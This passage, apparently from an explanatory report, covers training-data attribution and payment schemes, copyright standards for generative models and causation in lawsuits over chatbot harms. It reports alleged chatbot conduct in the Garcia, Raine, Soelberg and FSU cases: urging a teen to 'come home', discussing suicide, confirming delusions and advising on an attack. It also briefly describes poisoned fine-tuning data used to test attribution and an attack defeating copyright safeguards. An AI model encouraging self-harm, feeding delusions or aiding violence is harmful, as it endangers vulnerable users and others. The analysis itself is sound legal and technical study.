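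f-INE measures how easily we could distinguish training with an item from training without it. During a single training run, it collects one set of measurements from batches that include the item and another from batches that exclude it, then scores how far apart the two distributions are. The score reflects the spread of the measurements as well as their average.

Researchers tested f-INE by adding biased examples about Joe Biden to the data used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight language model. The 20% of the data that f-INE ranked highest contained more than 60% of the biased examples, compared with 44% for LESS, a method that uses only averages. Across three training runs, f-INE's scores also varied 64% less on average.

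### Removing groups

Removing one document that states a false dose may not change a chatbot's answer, because the chatbot can learn the same dose from duplicates. Testing whether it learned the dose from its training data therefore requires removing every document that states the dose, including paraphrases and translations, and retraining the model.

Adding up influence scores gives a poor estimate of the effect of removing a large group. Suppose that 50 of the 100 recorded doses are typos of 50 mg and the other 50 are correct at 5 mg, so the average is 27.5 mg. The formula predicts a drop of 0.225 mg for removing one typo, which adds up to 11.25 mg for all 50. The real drop is 22.5 mg, twice as much. With only one typo, the estimate was off by about 1%, because removing it barely changed the set of records. For this reason, Koh and Liang left the effect of removing whole groups as an open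 question.

Some methods can value groups directly. f-INE works on any subset of the data, and Data Shapley can treat each source as one contributor, as Ghorbani and Zou did with the health centres. The result depends on how the data is grouped. Removing everything from one publisher tests that publisher's contribution, but the model may still learn a false claim that also appears elsewhere.

### Owners who copy their own data

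Redundancy also gives data owners a reason to cheat. Suppose a buyer pays $60 for a fact and divides the money among documents according to their Shapley values. If two owners each supply one document that states the fact, each gets $30. If the first owner submits a second copy, each of the three documents earns $20, so that owner gets $40. If the first owner submits ten copies in total, that owner gets about $54.55 and the second gets about $5.45, although the extra copies add no new information.

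Banzhaf values remove the gain but not the harm to the other owner. With three copies, each document is worth a quarter of $60, or $15. The first owner, who holds two of them, still gets $30, but the second gets only $15. If the buyer then scales up the payments to spend the full $60, the split is $40 and $20 again.

Treating each owner as one contributor restores the equal split in this example, unless an owner can register under two names. It may not be enough when extra copies also give an owner's data more weight in training. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, study markets with many owners, where the model's score depends on the overall mix of data. In their model, an owner's Shapley value is approximately

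(number of items × usefulness of the owner's difference from the average) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(I − 1)) / (I × average number of items per owner)

where I is the number of owners. Copying every item doubles the first number and leaves the rest unchanged, so an owner with useful data could roughly double its value. The buyer should therefore remove duplicates before training as well as before calculating payments.

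### Choosing a method for debugging, selection or payment

For debugging, scores that take little compute, such as those from influence functions or f-INE, are good enough to produce a list of suspect training examples. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) uses influence functions to filter out bad examples and so improve reward models (models that score answers during training). The developer should then group the suspect examples with their near-duplicates and retrain several times without each group, alongside control runs with nothing removed.

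To select training data, the developer can use In-Run Data Shapley or another score to remove harmful data, then choose from the rest with a method that accounts for overlap. Simply keeping the highest-scoring items is safe only when they overlap little or the selected set can be large.

Payment is the hardest use of contribution scores, because small changes in a score can move money from one person to another. The most defensible starting point is the Shapley value of each owner's data as a whole, calculated after removing duplicates, since it divides the full amount and pays owners equally if they supplied the same information.

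But even routine data preparation can change the payments. In *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, Naggita and LaChance (2025) filled in missing entries in nine datasets using 12 common techniques. They found that the choice of technique changed the ranking of the data under all four valuation methods they tested, including Shapley and Banzhaf. Some methods also gave lower values to data from underrepresented groups. They argue that these problems may make the values unsuitable for setting prices.

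Publishing the values also creates a privacy risk. Fu and colleagues warn that a person's score can reveal that their record was in the training data, or that it was unusual. Adding enough random noise to hide this information often destroys the differences between scores that the payments depend on. Showing each owner only their own score reveals less, but makes it harder for anyone to check that the payments were divided fairly.

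## Testing whether a model copied a work and paying contributors

Under US copyright law, infringement requires that the defendant had access to the work, as well as similarity between the two works. If two poets independently write the same poem, each owns a copyright in it. So when a model's output closely resembles a work in its training data, a natural question is whether the model would have produced the same output without that work.

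### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, turn this question into a formal standard. They compare a model with a "safe" model trained without the work. In the strictest version, a model p is k-near access-free if, for every copyrighted work C, prompt x and output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ × safe_C(y | x)

At k = 0 the two models behave identically, and each extra bit of k doubles how much likelier the real model can make an output. Adding up all the outputs that are substantially similar to C gives a bound on copying:

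chance that the model copies C ≤ 2ᵏ × chance that the safe model does

Suppose the safe model has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of writing a poem by accident, and k is 20. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, the real model's chance of writing it is at most about 1 in 10²⁴. But if the safe model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing a short slogan, the bound is about 1,000, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The standard therefore protects long works much better than short ones.

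Training a safe model for every work would cost too much. Vyas and colleagues instead split the data into halves, with each work in only one half, and train a model on each. For any given work, one of the two models is safe. They then take the lower of the two models' probabilities for each output and rescale the results to add up to 100%. In their example, here with poems, each model has memorised one work:

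| | Poem 1 | Poem 2 | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the first half | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Model trained on the second half | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Lower of the two | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| After rescaling | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The combined model never copies either poem. It makes every other output twice as likely as the original models did, so k is 1.

Another version uses a model trained on all the data but rejects any output that it is more likely to produce than a safe model is, by more than a set limit. To test it, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two pictures to a set of small photos, and the full model reproduced both. With 3.5% of its outputs rejected, neither picture appeared in 2,000 samples. Even with a threshold of 500 for k, they estimate that the chance of an exact copy was below 1 in 2⁷⁰⁰⁰. That estimate does not cover close imitations.

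### When the safe model can copy too

Now suppose that a review in the second half of the data quotes the whole of Poem 1, and both models reproduce it 50% of the time. The lower of the two probabilities is then 50%, so if the models are otherwise the same, the combined model copies the poem half the time and still has a perfect k of 0. As in the two-document case, removing one source changes nothing because the other is enough for the model to reproduce the poem.

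Vyas and colleagues recommend removing near-duplicates together. If a work may appear in up to m items, they split the data into m + 1 parts so that at least one part lacks it. For a work that appears in 1,000 items, that could mean training 1,001 models, each on about a thousandth of the data. The method also requires knowing which items contain the work. Quotations and close summaries are harder to find than duplicates, and several short extracts may together let a model rebuild a long passage.

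If a user pastes in a poem and asks for a copy, the safe model will repeat it too, so the real model meets the standard. Vyas and colleagues accept this result, since nobody blames a word processor when someone pastes a poem into it.

A more troubling prompt describes only a work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) imagines that each half-model contains a lookup table from descriptions to works. Given a description of Poem 1, the first half-model returns the poem with certainty, while the second has, say, a 10⁻²⁰ chance of writing it. Taking the lower probability for each output leaves 10⁻²⁰ for the poem and 0 for everything else, so rescaling raises the poem's probability to 100%. The bound still holds, but k for this prompt is about 66 and the bound equals 1, so it does not limit the probability of copying.

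Capping k for each prompt does not prevent copying, because small leaks add up across prompts. Suppose the safe model answers every prompt with a random bit, while the real model answers with whichever bit of its training data the prompt requests. No answer is more than twice as likely from the real model as from the safe one, so k is 1, but a user can reconstruct the whole dataset by requesting each bit in turn.

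Nobody would build these models in practice, but Cohen also discusses an attack that Li, Shen and Kawaguchi ran on an image generator with this kind of protection. Prompts using a picture's original caption produced an infringing image 0.40% of the time. Keeping the closest match from repeated attempts raised this to 13.64%, and prompts designed to defeat the protection raised it to 77.36%. The protection they tested differed somewhat from the method Vyas and colleagues proposed, so the attack is strong but not conclusive evidence against that method.

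### Influence without infringement

In *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?* (2023), Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues argue that tests of this kind are both too strict and too lenient. The tests are too strict because the law often allows a new work to depend heavily on an old one. The rap group 2 Live Crew could not have written its parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman" without the original, but the US Supreme Court refused to hold the group liable. A model trained without the song would almost never write the parody, so near access-freeness would suppress it. It can also suppress a fact or a bookkeeping method that appears in only one book, although anyone may use either.

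Counterfactual tests of copying are too lenient because protected expression can reach a model indirectly. Andy Warhol based a series of portraits of the singer Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. A model trained on the portraits but not the photograph could infringe Goldsmith's copyright, even though excluding the photograph from the training data would change nothing.

Another objection to near access-freeness, which Cohen quotes from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, is that someone who copies a work cannot escape liability by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. This is a case of preemption, and the law matches the intuition that an unused backup source does not excuse the copying. Cohen agrees that near access-freeness would fail as a legal defence once a model had copied something. It can still help a developer who wants to make copying rarer.

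Elkin-Koren and colleagues would rather use such measurements as evidence and leave the verdict to a court. The measurements could show, for example, how original an element of a work is compared with the rest of the training data.

### Cohen's clean room

Cohen's replacement still compares the real model with one trained without the work, but the second model's training data also excludes everything derived from the work, such as copies and adaptations. The test covers everything a user does with the model, over any number of prompts. It is named after the "clean room" in reverse engineering, where a team builds a compatible product from a description without seeing the original.

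The standard uses two probabilities:

- β is the most risk a user may have of copying a work when using a model trained without it.
- κ is the most risk that user may then have of copying with the real model.

A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every user whose probability of copying is at most β in the clean room has a probability of at most κ in reality. The standard doesn't protect someone who pastes in a poem and asks for a copy, because they would copy it in the clean room too. It does protect someone who only describes an idea, because they should almost never reproduce an existing poem in the clean room, and so the lookup-table model fails the standard.

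Cohen proves that developers can meet the standard under two conditions. First, training must be differentially private, which means that adding or removing one item changes the chance of any result by at most a factor of e^ε (in the simplest version). Second, the dataset must be "golden", with at most one item derived from any copyrighted work. If the dataset draws on N copyrighted works, then

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β

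With ε = 5, N = 200,000 and β at one in a billion, a user's risk of copying is at most about 3%. With 10,000 works it is at most 0.15%. But if β is one in a million, the limit for 200,000 works is above 100%, so there is no guarantee at all. Cohen guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a β somewhere around these two values. (Cohen's own example says that someone who accepts a 10% risk with 200,000 works needs a β of about one in a million, but the formula gives about three in a billion.)

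Cohen thinks a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and calls one large enough to pre-train a foundation model "hopeless". Nobody, including the user, can check β either. Cohen therefore suggests a simpler rule, under which the model's provider pays if its training data contained too many copies of the work. Experts can count copies far more easily than reconstruct what a user would have done. The weakness is that the rule sets no conditions on users, so someone could deliberately extract a widely copied work and leave the provider to pay.

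### Sharing revenue by contribution

Instead of preventing a model from using a work, a company could pay for the use. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose dividing the revenue from each output by Shapley value. The value of a group of owners S is

v(S) = log [p_S(output) / p_∅(output)]

where p_S is a model trained on public-domain data plus the group's data, and p_∅ is a model trained on public-domain data alone. Each owner's share is their Shapley value divided by the total, with negative values counted as zero.

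Suppose the public-domain model has a one in a million chance of producing a certain logo. Adding owner A's data raises this to 1 in 10,000, adding B's raises it to 1 in 100,000, and adding both raises it to 1 in 10,000. If the value of data is the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which it raises the probability, A's data alone is worth 2, B's alone is worth 1, and both together are worth 2. The Shapley values are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so A gets 75 cents of each dollar and B gets 25. Paying by leave-one-out value would give B nothing, because removing B's data while keeping A's doesn't change the probability.

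Wang and colleagues tested this on image models fine-tuned with different combinations of works by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt. The largest share went to the painter whose style an image imitated. For a medical abstract, a collection of medical abstracts had the highest value and European Parliament proceedings had a negative value. These are easy cases because the sources are so different. There was also no known correct split to compare with the results.

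When the model drew logos for Coca-Cola and DHL, neither of which was among the four owners, the owners' shares were nearly equal. Wang and colleagues consider this fair. But dividing each owner's value by the total removes any information about how small the contributions are. If two owners both have a value of 0.01, each gets half the money, just as they would if both values were 10. It would make more sense to reduce the total payment when the owners' data made little difference.

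The method requires a model for each combination of owners, which means 16 models for four owners and over a million for 20. Wang and colleagues therefore expect it to work best with a handful of large owners, and suggest calculating shares for only a sample of outputs. In *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions*, Si and Pei (2024) explain why one owner earned more than another by looking for the smallest set of items that would reverse the ranking if it moved from the higher-paid owner to the lower-paid one.

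In *Computational Copyright*, Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023) propose paying royalties for AI-generated music through a system modelled on YouTube's Content ID, which detects songs in videos and shares the videos' revenue with the songs' owners. They estimate how removing a training track would change a generated song, and their estimates agreed reasonably well with actual retraining. Similarity in sound was a poor substitute because it identified the most influential tracks but missed much of the influence of the rest.

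Deng and colleagues conclude that similarity is a bad basis for royalties. However, much of the influence that similarity misses may come from style and ideas, so paying for all influence would reward contributors for things that copyright leaves free for everyone. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible compromise, with a licence fee for all training data and a small extra payment when an output closely resembles a rare creative element.

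### A flat sum per book

In July 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to the largest known copyright recovery in history, a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had taken from pirate websites. Payments do not depend on how much each book contributed to Anthropic's models. The company will pay about $3,000 per book for more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026) reports that the judge rejected objections that the payout was too small.

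An earlier ruling in the case found that training on copyrighted books was legal but acquiring pirated copies was not. The settlement therefore compensates owners for how Anthropic got their books, regardless of how much the books contributed to the model. If Anthropic had bought the same books, the model would presumably have been much the same.

To compare the rules, suppose a company sets aside $9,000 for three books. Two are medical handbooks that list the same drug doses, and either is enough for the company's chatbot to answer correctly. The third is a poetry collection that never affects an answer.

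| Payment rule | Handbook 1 | Handbook 2 | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out value | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Shapley value | $4,500 | $4,500 | $0 |
| Flat sum per book | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |

The flat sum is easy to calculate and check, but it pays by the number of books. If the poet had published the collection as three volumes, each of the five books would earn $1,800, and the poet would get $5,400. The Anthropic settlement is hard to exploit this way because it covers past downloads, but a permanent scheme would encourage people to publish many short books.

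### Gaming a contribution payment

Owners can game contribution-based payments in other ways. Wang and colleagues note that an owner could pad a dataset with uncopyrighted or AI-generated images. Owners can also profit by splitting their data between accounts, even without duplicating any of it. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, give an example in which a model needs data from both A and B, so each gets half the payment. If A splits its data between two accounts and the model needs all of it, each of the three accounts gets a third, and A's total rises to two thirds.

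They prove that no payment rule can both match the Shapley values of the registered accounts exactly and make such splits unprofitable in every case. They partly solve this by grouping near-identical items and paying each group as one contributor. In simulated attacks using duplicates and near-duplicates, cheats earned 1.74 times their honest payment under ordinary Shapley values and 0.96 times under the grouped version. Grouping cannot detect a split like A's because the two accounts hold different data. To stop that, a platform would need to check who owns each account or charge for registration. In this example, charging more than a sixth of the total payment to register the second account would make the split unprofitable.

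Owners could also create fake demand. Many streaming services pool their subscription revenue and divide it by each owner's share of plays. Suppose an AI music service does the same with 1,000 subscribers who pay $10 each. If 999 of them generate 100 songs each, and the last is a musician who generates 10,000 songs that draw only on their own work, the musician gets about 9% of the $10,000 pool, or $910, for a $10 subscription. Some services instead divide each subscriber's fee among only the artists that subscriber plays. Under that rule, the musician could get back no more than their own $10.

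## Proving causation in court when a chatbot is blamed

A payment scheme can divide money without proving that any one contributor made a difference. Someone who sues a company over a chatbot usually has to prove it. Besides a fault or a defective product, the claimant must show two kinds of causation:

- **Factual cause:** the harm would probably not have happened without the company's wrongful conduct, or the conduct meets one of the substitutes for that test.
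- **Proximate cause** (or legal cause): the harm is closely enough connected to the conduct for the law to hold the company responsible.

The rulings described below mostly decide whether a claim can go ahead, and at that stage judges work from what the claimants allege. None of the rulings decides whether a chatbot caused anyone's death.

### The but-for rule and its exceptions

Section 26 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, makes the but-for test the general rule for factual cause. If a company's fault was leaving out a safeguard, the question is whether the harm would still have happened had the same chatbot included it.

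Section 27 makes an exception for overdetermination, and treats each of the sufficient causes as a factual cause, as the NESS test would.

California courts instead ask whether the conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, traces this test to *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), in which a 12-year-old boy drowned in a lake on a trip with another family. The jury found that the family was negligent but that their negligence was not a "proximate cause" of his death. The California Supreme Court rejected the jury instruction because the word "proximate" could make jurors look for whatever was nearest in time, such as the boy's inability to swim. Jurors could easily make the same mistake about a suicide, where the last event is always the person's own act.

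The "substantial factor" test differs little from the but-for test in most cases, although it sounds looser. California's standard jury instructions generally tell jurors that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it. The main exception is for causes that would each have been enough alone to produce the harm.

In *March v Stramare* (1991), the High Court of Australia explained why the but-for test can't be the only test of causation. A drunk driver hit a truck that another man had parked in the middle of a street at 1 am with its hazard lights on. The crash would not have happened if the driver had been sober or if the truck had not been parked there, so both the drinking and the parking passed the test. A lower court had treated the drinking as the only real cause, but the High Court restored an earlier ruling that held the truck's side 30% responsible.

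Chief Justice Mason gave two reasons for going beyond the but-for test. The test fails when two causes are each sufficient to cause the harm, and it can't settle when a later careless act should excuse an earlier one, because that decision takes common sense and value judgements. Justice McHugh preferred to keep but-for as the test of causation and treat the value judgements as a separate question. Most Australian states later put a similar separation into law. The separation is useful in AI cases because experts can help a court work out what a safeguard would have changed, but they have no special authority on whether a company should answer for a user's crime.

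### When the user's own act breaks the chain

A superseding cause is a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, even though the earlier conduct passes the but-for test. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause because it is deliberate, but they recognise exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a negligent defendant can be liable if the negligence caused a mental condition that left the person unable to control the impulse to commit suicide. If the person understood the act and could have refrained from it, the suicide is a superseding cause. Hospitals and others who take custody of someone may also have a duty to prevent suicide.

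A crime by someone else often breaks the chain of causation, but usually not when the danger of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. A hotel that hands a guest's key to a stranger can't escape liability for a theft by arguing that the stranger committed it. By the same reasoning, a company that knew its chatbot encouraged suicidal users to kill themselves would struggle to argue that a user's suicide was unforeseeable. The claimant would still have to prove that the encouragement made a difference.

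California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A company therefore cannot treat the chatbot's own behaviour as the superseding cause. It can still present other evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people. For example, it can argue that the user would have come to the same harm without the chatbot.

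### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after about ten months on Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, its two founders and Google. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app and that a character had urged him to "come home" moments before his death. In the main ruling, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (21 May 2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida assumed that her allegations were true and let most of her claims proceed.

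The product liability claims could go ahead only if they concerned defects in the app's design, rather than ideas the characters expressed. Garcia's list of defects included the lack of age checks and characters that imitated human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that Sewell's harmful conversations were possible only because of such defects. This is a but-for claim, which would have needed evidence at trial. The app was rated for ages 12 and over at the time, so an age check that only enforced the rating would have let a 14-year-old in. Garcia would have needed to show that a proper check would have kept Sewell out or given him a safer version.

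Law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, calls the line between an app's defects and its ideas illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He has a point, since any effect of the design reached Sewell through the characters' words. But the distinction at least lets the court compare the app with a definite alternative, the same app with a different design.

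The judge also had to find a duty of care. Florida law generally imposes no duty to prevent the suicide of someone outside one's custody or control, and Garcia accepted that the defendants never had physical custody of her son. The judge relied instead on a broader rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others must take precautions if they can control that risk.

Garcia's claim about missing warnings depended on what she would have done if she had known the dangers. She alleged that she would have stopped Sewell from using the app. In Florida, such a claim fails if the claimant did not read the warnings or already knew the risks. The defendants argued that Garcia had to allege a history of heeding warnings, but the judge knew of no legal authority requiring this. The evidence at trial could have helped either side. Sewell's parents had confiscated his phone, which suggests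 they would have acted on a warning, but he found it five days later.

Google's role shows how little a but-for link can establish by itself. Garcia alleged that without Google's computing hardware, Character.AI "wouldn't be a product". If so, Google's services pass the test, but so does the electricity supply. To hold a component maker liable in Florida, a claimant must show one of two things:

- The component was itself defective and caused the harm.
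- The component's maker substantially participated in building it into the product, this made the product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

The judge allowed the claim against Google because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app and had given the app's makers access to Google's computing infrastructure. She said the app's use of technology similar to Google's published work would not be enough on its own. She also allowed a claim that Google knowingly assisted the wrongdoing, partly because Google had allegedly tailored its services to the app's makers.

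Goldman worries that any company that lets others build on its language model could now be strictly liable for the results. The first of the two routes leaves this possibility open, because it doesn't require the company to have participated in the finished product. But the claimant would still have to prove that the model was defective and that this defect, rather than something the app's developer added, caused the harm.

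The judge refused to let the defendants appeal early, according to slides on chatbot liability by George Mason University (2026). In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no judge or jury tested Garcia's account of what caused her son's death.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents say that his death was the predictable result of "deliberate design choices". Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports their allegation that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. If these counts are right, they are strong evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger, but weaker evidence of factual cause, because they do not show what Adam would have done if ChatGPT had responded differently.

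One of the causal arguments in OpenAI's answer to the lawsuit is that Adam said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. If OpenAI means that he would have died when he did even without ChatGPT, it is denying factual cause. If it means only that he was unusually vulnerable, the argument is much weaker, because US courts generally hold defendants responsible for the harm they cause even if the victim's vulnerability contributed to it. Encouragement can also make the difference for a vulnerable person when it would not for someone else.

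Bloomberg Law also reports OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. This is good evidence that one more referral would not have saved him. It is much weaker evidence about what would have happened if ChatGPT had ended the conversations or refused to discuss methods, so the argument's strength depends on which safeguard the family says was missing.

OpenAI also blames other people's conduct. According to TechSpot, it says that Adam's "misuse" or "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm, and that its terms forbid asking for advice about suicide. Breaking the terms does not make the use unforeseeable, especially if OpenAI had a system for flagging such messages. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. If some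 of them missed a chance to help, their failure could be a but-for cause of the harm, but OpenAI's conduct could still be one too.

A trial on these questions may be some way off. In the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a judge grouped Raine with 11 other suits on 3 February and paused them all until a new judge took over. Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the claimants' lawyers expected 50 or more. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October.

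### Two deaths, two causal questions

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Adams's estate is suing OpenAI in California state court, and Soelberg's estate is suing it in federal court. Both suits rely on many of the same conversations, in which ChatGPT allegedly confirmed Soelberg's delusions that people were spying on him and trying to kill him. His estate claims that the deaths "would not have occurred but for" his relationship with ChatGPT, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

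OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second suit because it overlapped with the first. He refused on 13 April 2026, writing that whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. The state case is about the killing of Adams, and the federal case is about the suicide (Daily Journal, 2026).

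The but-for test could give different answers for the killing and the suicide. Suppose a safeguard would have stopped ChatGPT from agreeing with Soelberg that his mother, Adams, was a threat, but would not have affected his other delusions. The killing might then pass the test while the suicide fails, because he might still have killed himself later. But if he killed himself only because he had killed her, preventing the killing would also have prevented the suicide.

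The two suits also face different legal obstacles. In the suit over Adams's death, OpenAI can argue that Soelberg's crime was a superseding cause. In the suit over Soelberg's own death, it can point to his deliberate act and to the earlier problems that his estate describes, including a divorce and alcohol abuse. The ruling decided only that both suits could continue at the same time.

### The Florida State University shooting

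A gunman killed two people at Florida State University on 17 April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. Prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, on weapons and on where and when he would find the most potential victims (Fortune, 2026). Ikner had pleaded not guilty when Joshi filed her suit. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

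OpenAI told reporters that ChatGPT had given factual answers widely available on the internet and had not encouraged illegal activity. This resembles the backup-page case, with an ordinary web search as the backup. If Ikner would have found the same information and carried out the same attack without ChatGPT, its answers fail the but-for test. Section 27 of the Restatement would not clearly support the claim, because it covers acts that actually occurred, and the web search is hypothetical.

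But the answer depends on how the court describes the outcome. Chabba lived in South Carolina and was visiting the campus for work. If ChatGPT's advice changed the time or place of the attack, he might have survived without that advice, even if Ikner would have attacked someone anyway. The connection would also be more than a coincidence of timing, because advice about the busiest hours makes an attack more dangerous.

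According to PBS, Joshi also says that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate a planned attack. CyberScoop reports her allegation that ChatGPT could recall earlier conversations, so OpenAI should have recognised the threat from hundreds of chats taken together. Causation on this claim depends on whether an alert would have reached the police in time and led them to stop the attack, so OpenAI's point about public information Ikner could have found elsewhere does not answer it.

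In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). If the judge agrees that OpenAI had no duty, the claim for failing to warn will end before anyone decides whether a warning would have worked. The parties also disagree about free speech, and Joshi replies that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

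### When European courts presume the link

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) will soon help claimants by making manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and the harms it covers include medically recognised damage to psychological health. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, one day earlier than the date originally set, which the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed. A chatbot released earlier stays under the old rules unless an update or continued learning substantially modifies it.

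The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But courts must presume the link in either of two situations:

- **Typical damage.** The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
- **Excessive difficulty.** Even after the company has disclosed its evidence, proving the link is excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the link is likely.

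The first presumption fits a case in which a chatbot gives wrong doses and the user takes an overdose. It fits a suicide less well, because courts judge what is typical mainly from similar cases, and they have decided few of those.

The second rule was written with AI in mind, and the introduction to the Directive gives the example of a claimant who would have to explain an AI system's inner workings. In many chatbot cases, though, the hard part is proving what the user would have done after a different reply, which would be just as hard if the adviser had been a person. The rule mentions technical complexity as a particular source of difficulty but not the only one, so national courts could decide either way whether this difficulty counts.

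"Likely" has no numerical threshold. The introduction says that national law often requires a high degree of probability, and that the claimant should need less when proof is excessively difficult. In a country where judges normally require near certainty, a 70% chance that the defect caused the harm might therefore be enough, but it is unclear whether 40% would be.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. In the wrong-dose example, it might use messages to show that the user had decided on the dose before asking the chatbot. It might instead show that a web page would have misled the user anyway. The Directive does not define a causal link, so the courts must decide whether this second kind of evidence is enough.

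Other people's conduct does less to limit a company's liability in Europe than in the United States. If a defect and a third party's act both caused the damage, the company's liability to the victim stays the same. A court that found that a defective chatbot helped cause a shooting could not reduce the company's liability on the ground that the gunman also caused it. The company could still argue that the shooting would have happened without the defect. Fault by the injured person can reduce or remove liability, but a product must also be safe for some kinds of foreseeable misuse, including by children. An argument like OpenAI's in Raine could therefore fail if the court thought that teenagers predictably ask chatbots about suicide.

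An app's maker and the maker of a defective model inside it can be jointly and severally liable for the same damage.

A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped people suing over a company's fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's output or its failure to produce one. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage, which is the harder step in most of the cases above. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, so national rules still govern these claims.

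### Evidence for running the counterfactual

The most important evidence is the complete record of the conversations, since each side tends to quote different parts. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says that the Raine family's complaint quoted selectively from Adam's chats, and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. The family later chose to keep only some of them sealed. Families may also have trouble getting the records. Garcia (2025) told the US Senate that no parent should hear that their child's last words "belong to a corporation".

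Under the new European Union rules, a claimant with a plausible case can make the company disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose this evidence or if the product lacks logging that the law requires. The claimant must still prove that the defect caused the harm, but these presumptions give companies a strong reason to keep records.

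A court that wants to test what a safeguard would have changed needs more than the transcript:

- the exact model version behind each reply, with its hidden instructions and settings
- anything the chatbot had stored about the user from earlier conversations
- warnings from the company's monitoring systems, with their times
- the safeguards that were available, including any that the company had tested and not used
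- other evidence of the user's plans and state of mind, such as searches, messages to friends and medical records

A company may update a chatbot several times during months of conversation, so it matters which version is tested. One set of tests might still serve many lawsuits if they involve the same version. Claimants who asked the Superior Court of California to coordinate their cases said the cases involved the same version of ChatGPT.

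With this evidence, experts could restore a conversation to the moment before a disputed reply and generate, say, 200 replies with the original settings and 200 with the safeguard on. Reviewers who don't know which settings produced each reply would mark the dangerous ones. If they marked 160 of the replies made with the original settings (80%) and 10 of those made with the safeguard on (5%), that would be convincing evidence that the safeguard would have changed the chatbot's behaviour.

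It would not show that the user would have lived. If a safe reply had a 30% chance of preventing this user's death, the chance that the safeguard would have done so is 0.95 × 0.30, or about 29%. A court that requires more than 50% would reject the claim. Even with a nearly perfect safeguard, the claimant has to show that a safe reply had at least a 53% chance of working. (Some courts award damages in proportion to the probability, but only in limited kinds of case.)

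The result also depends on how much of the conversation the test covers. Suppose the chatbot had ten opportunities to give a safe reply, and each reply would have had a 7% chance of saving the user. If these chances were independent, the probability that at least one reply would have worked is about 52%, just enough for the claim to succeed. But the chances probably aren't independent, since someone who ignores nine safe replies is likely to ignore the tenth.

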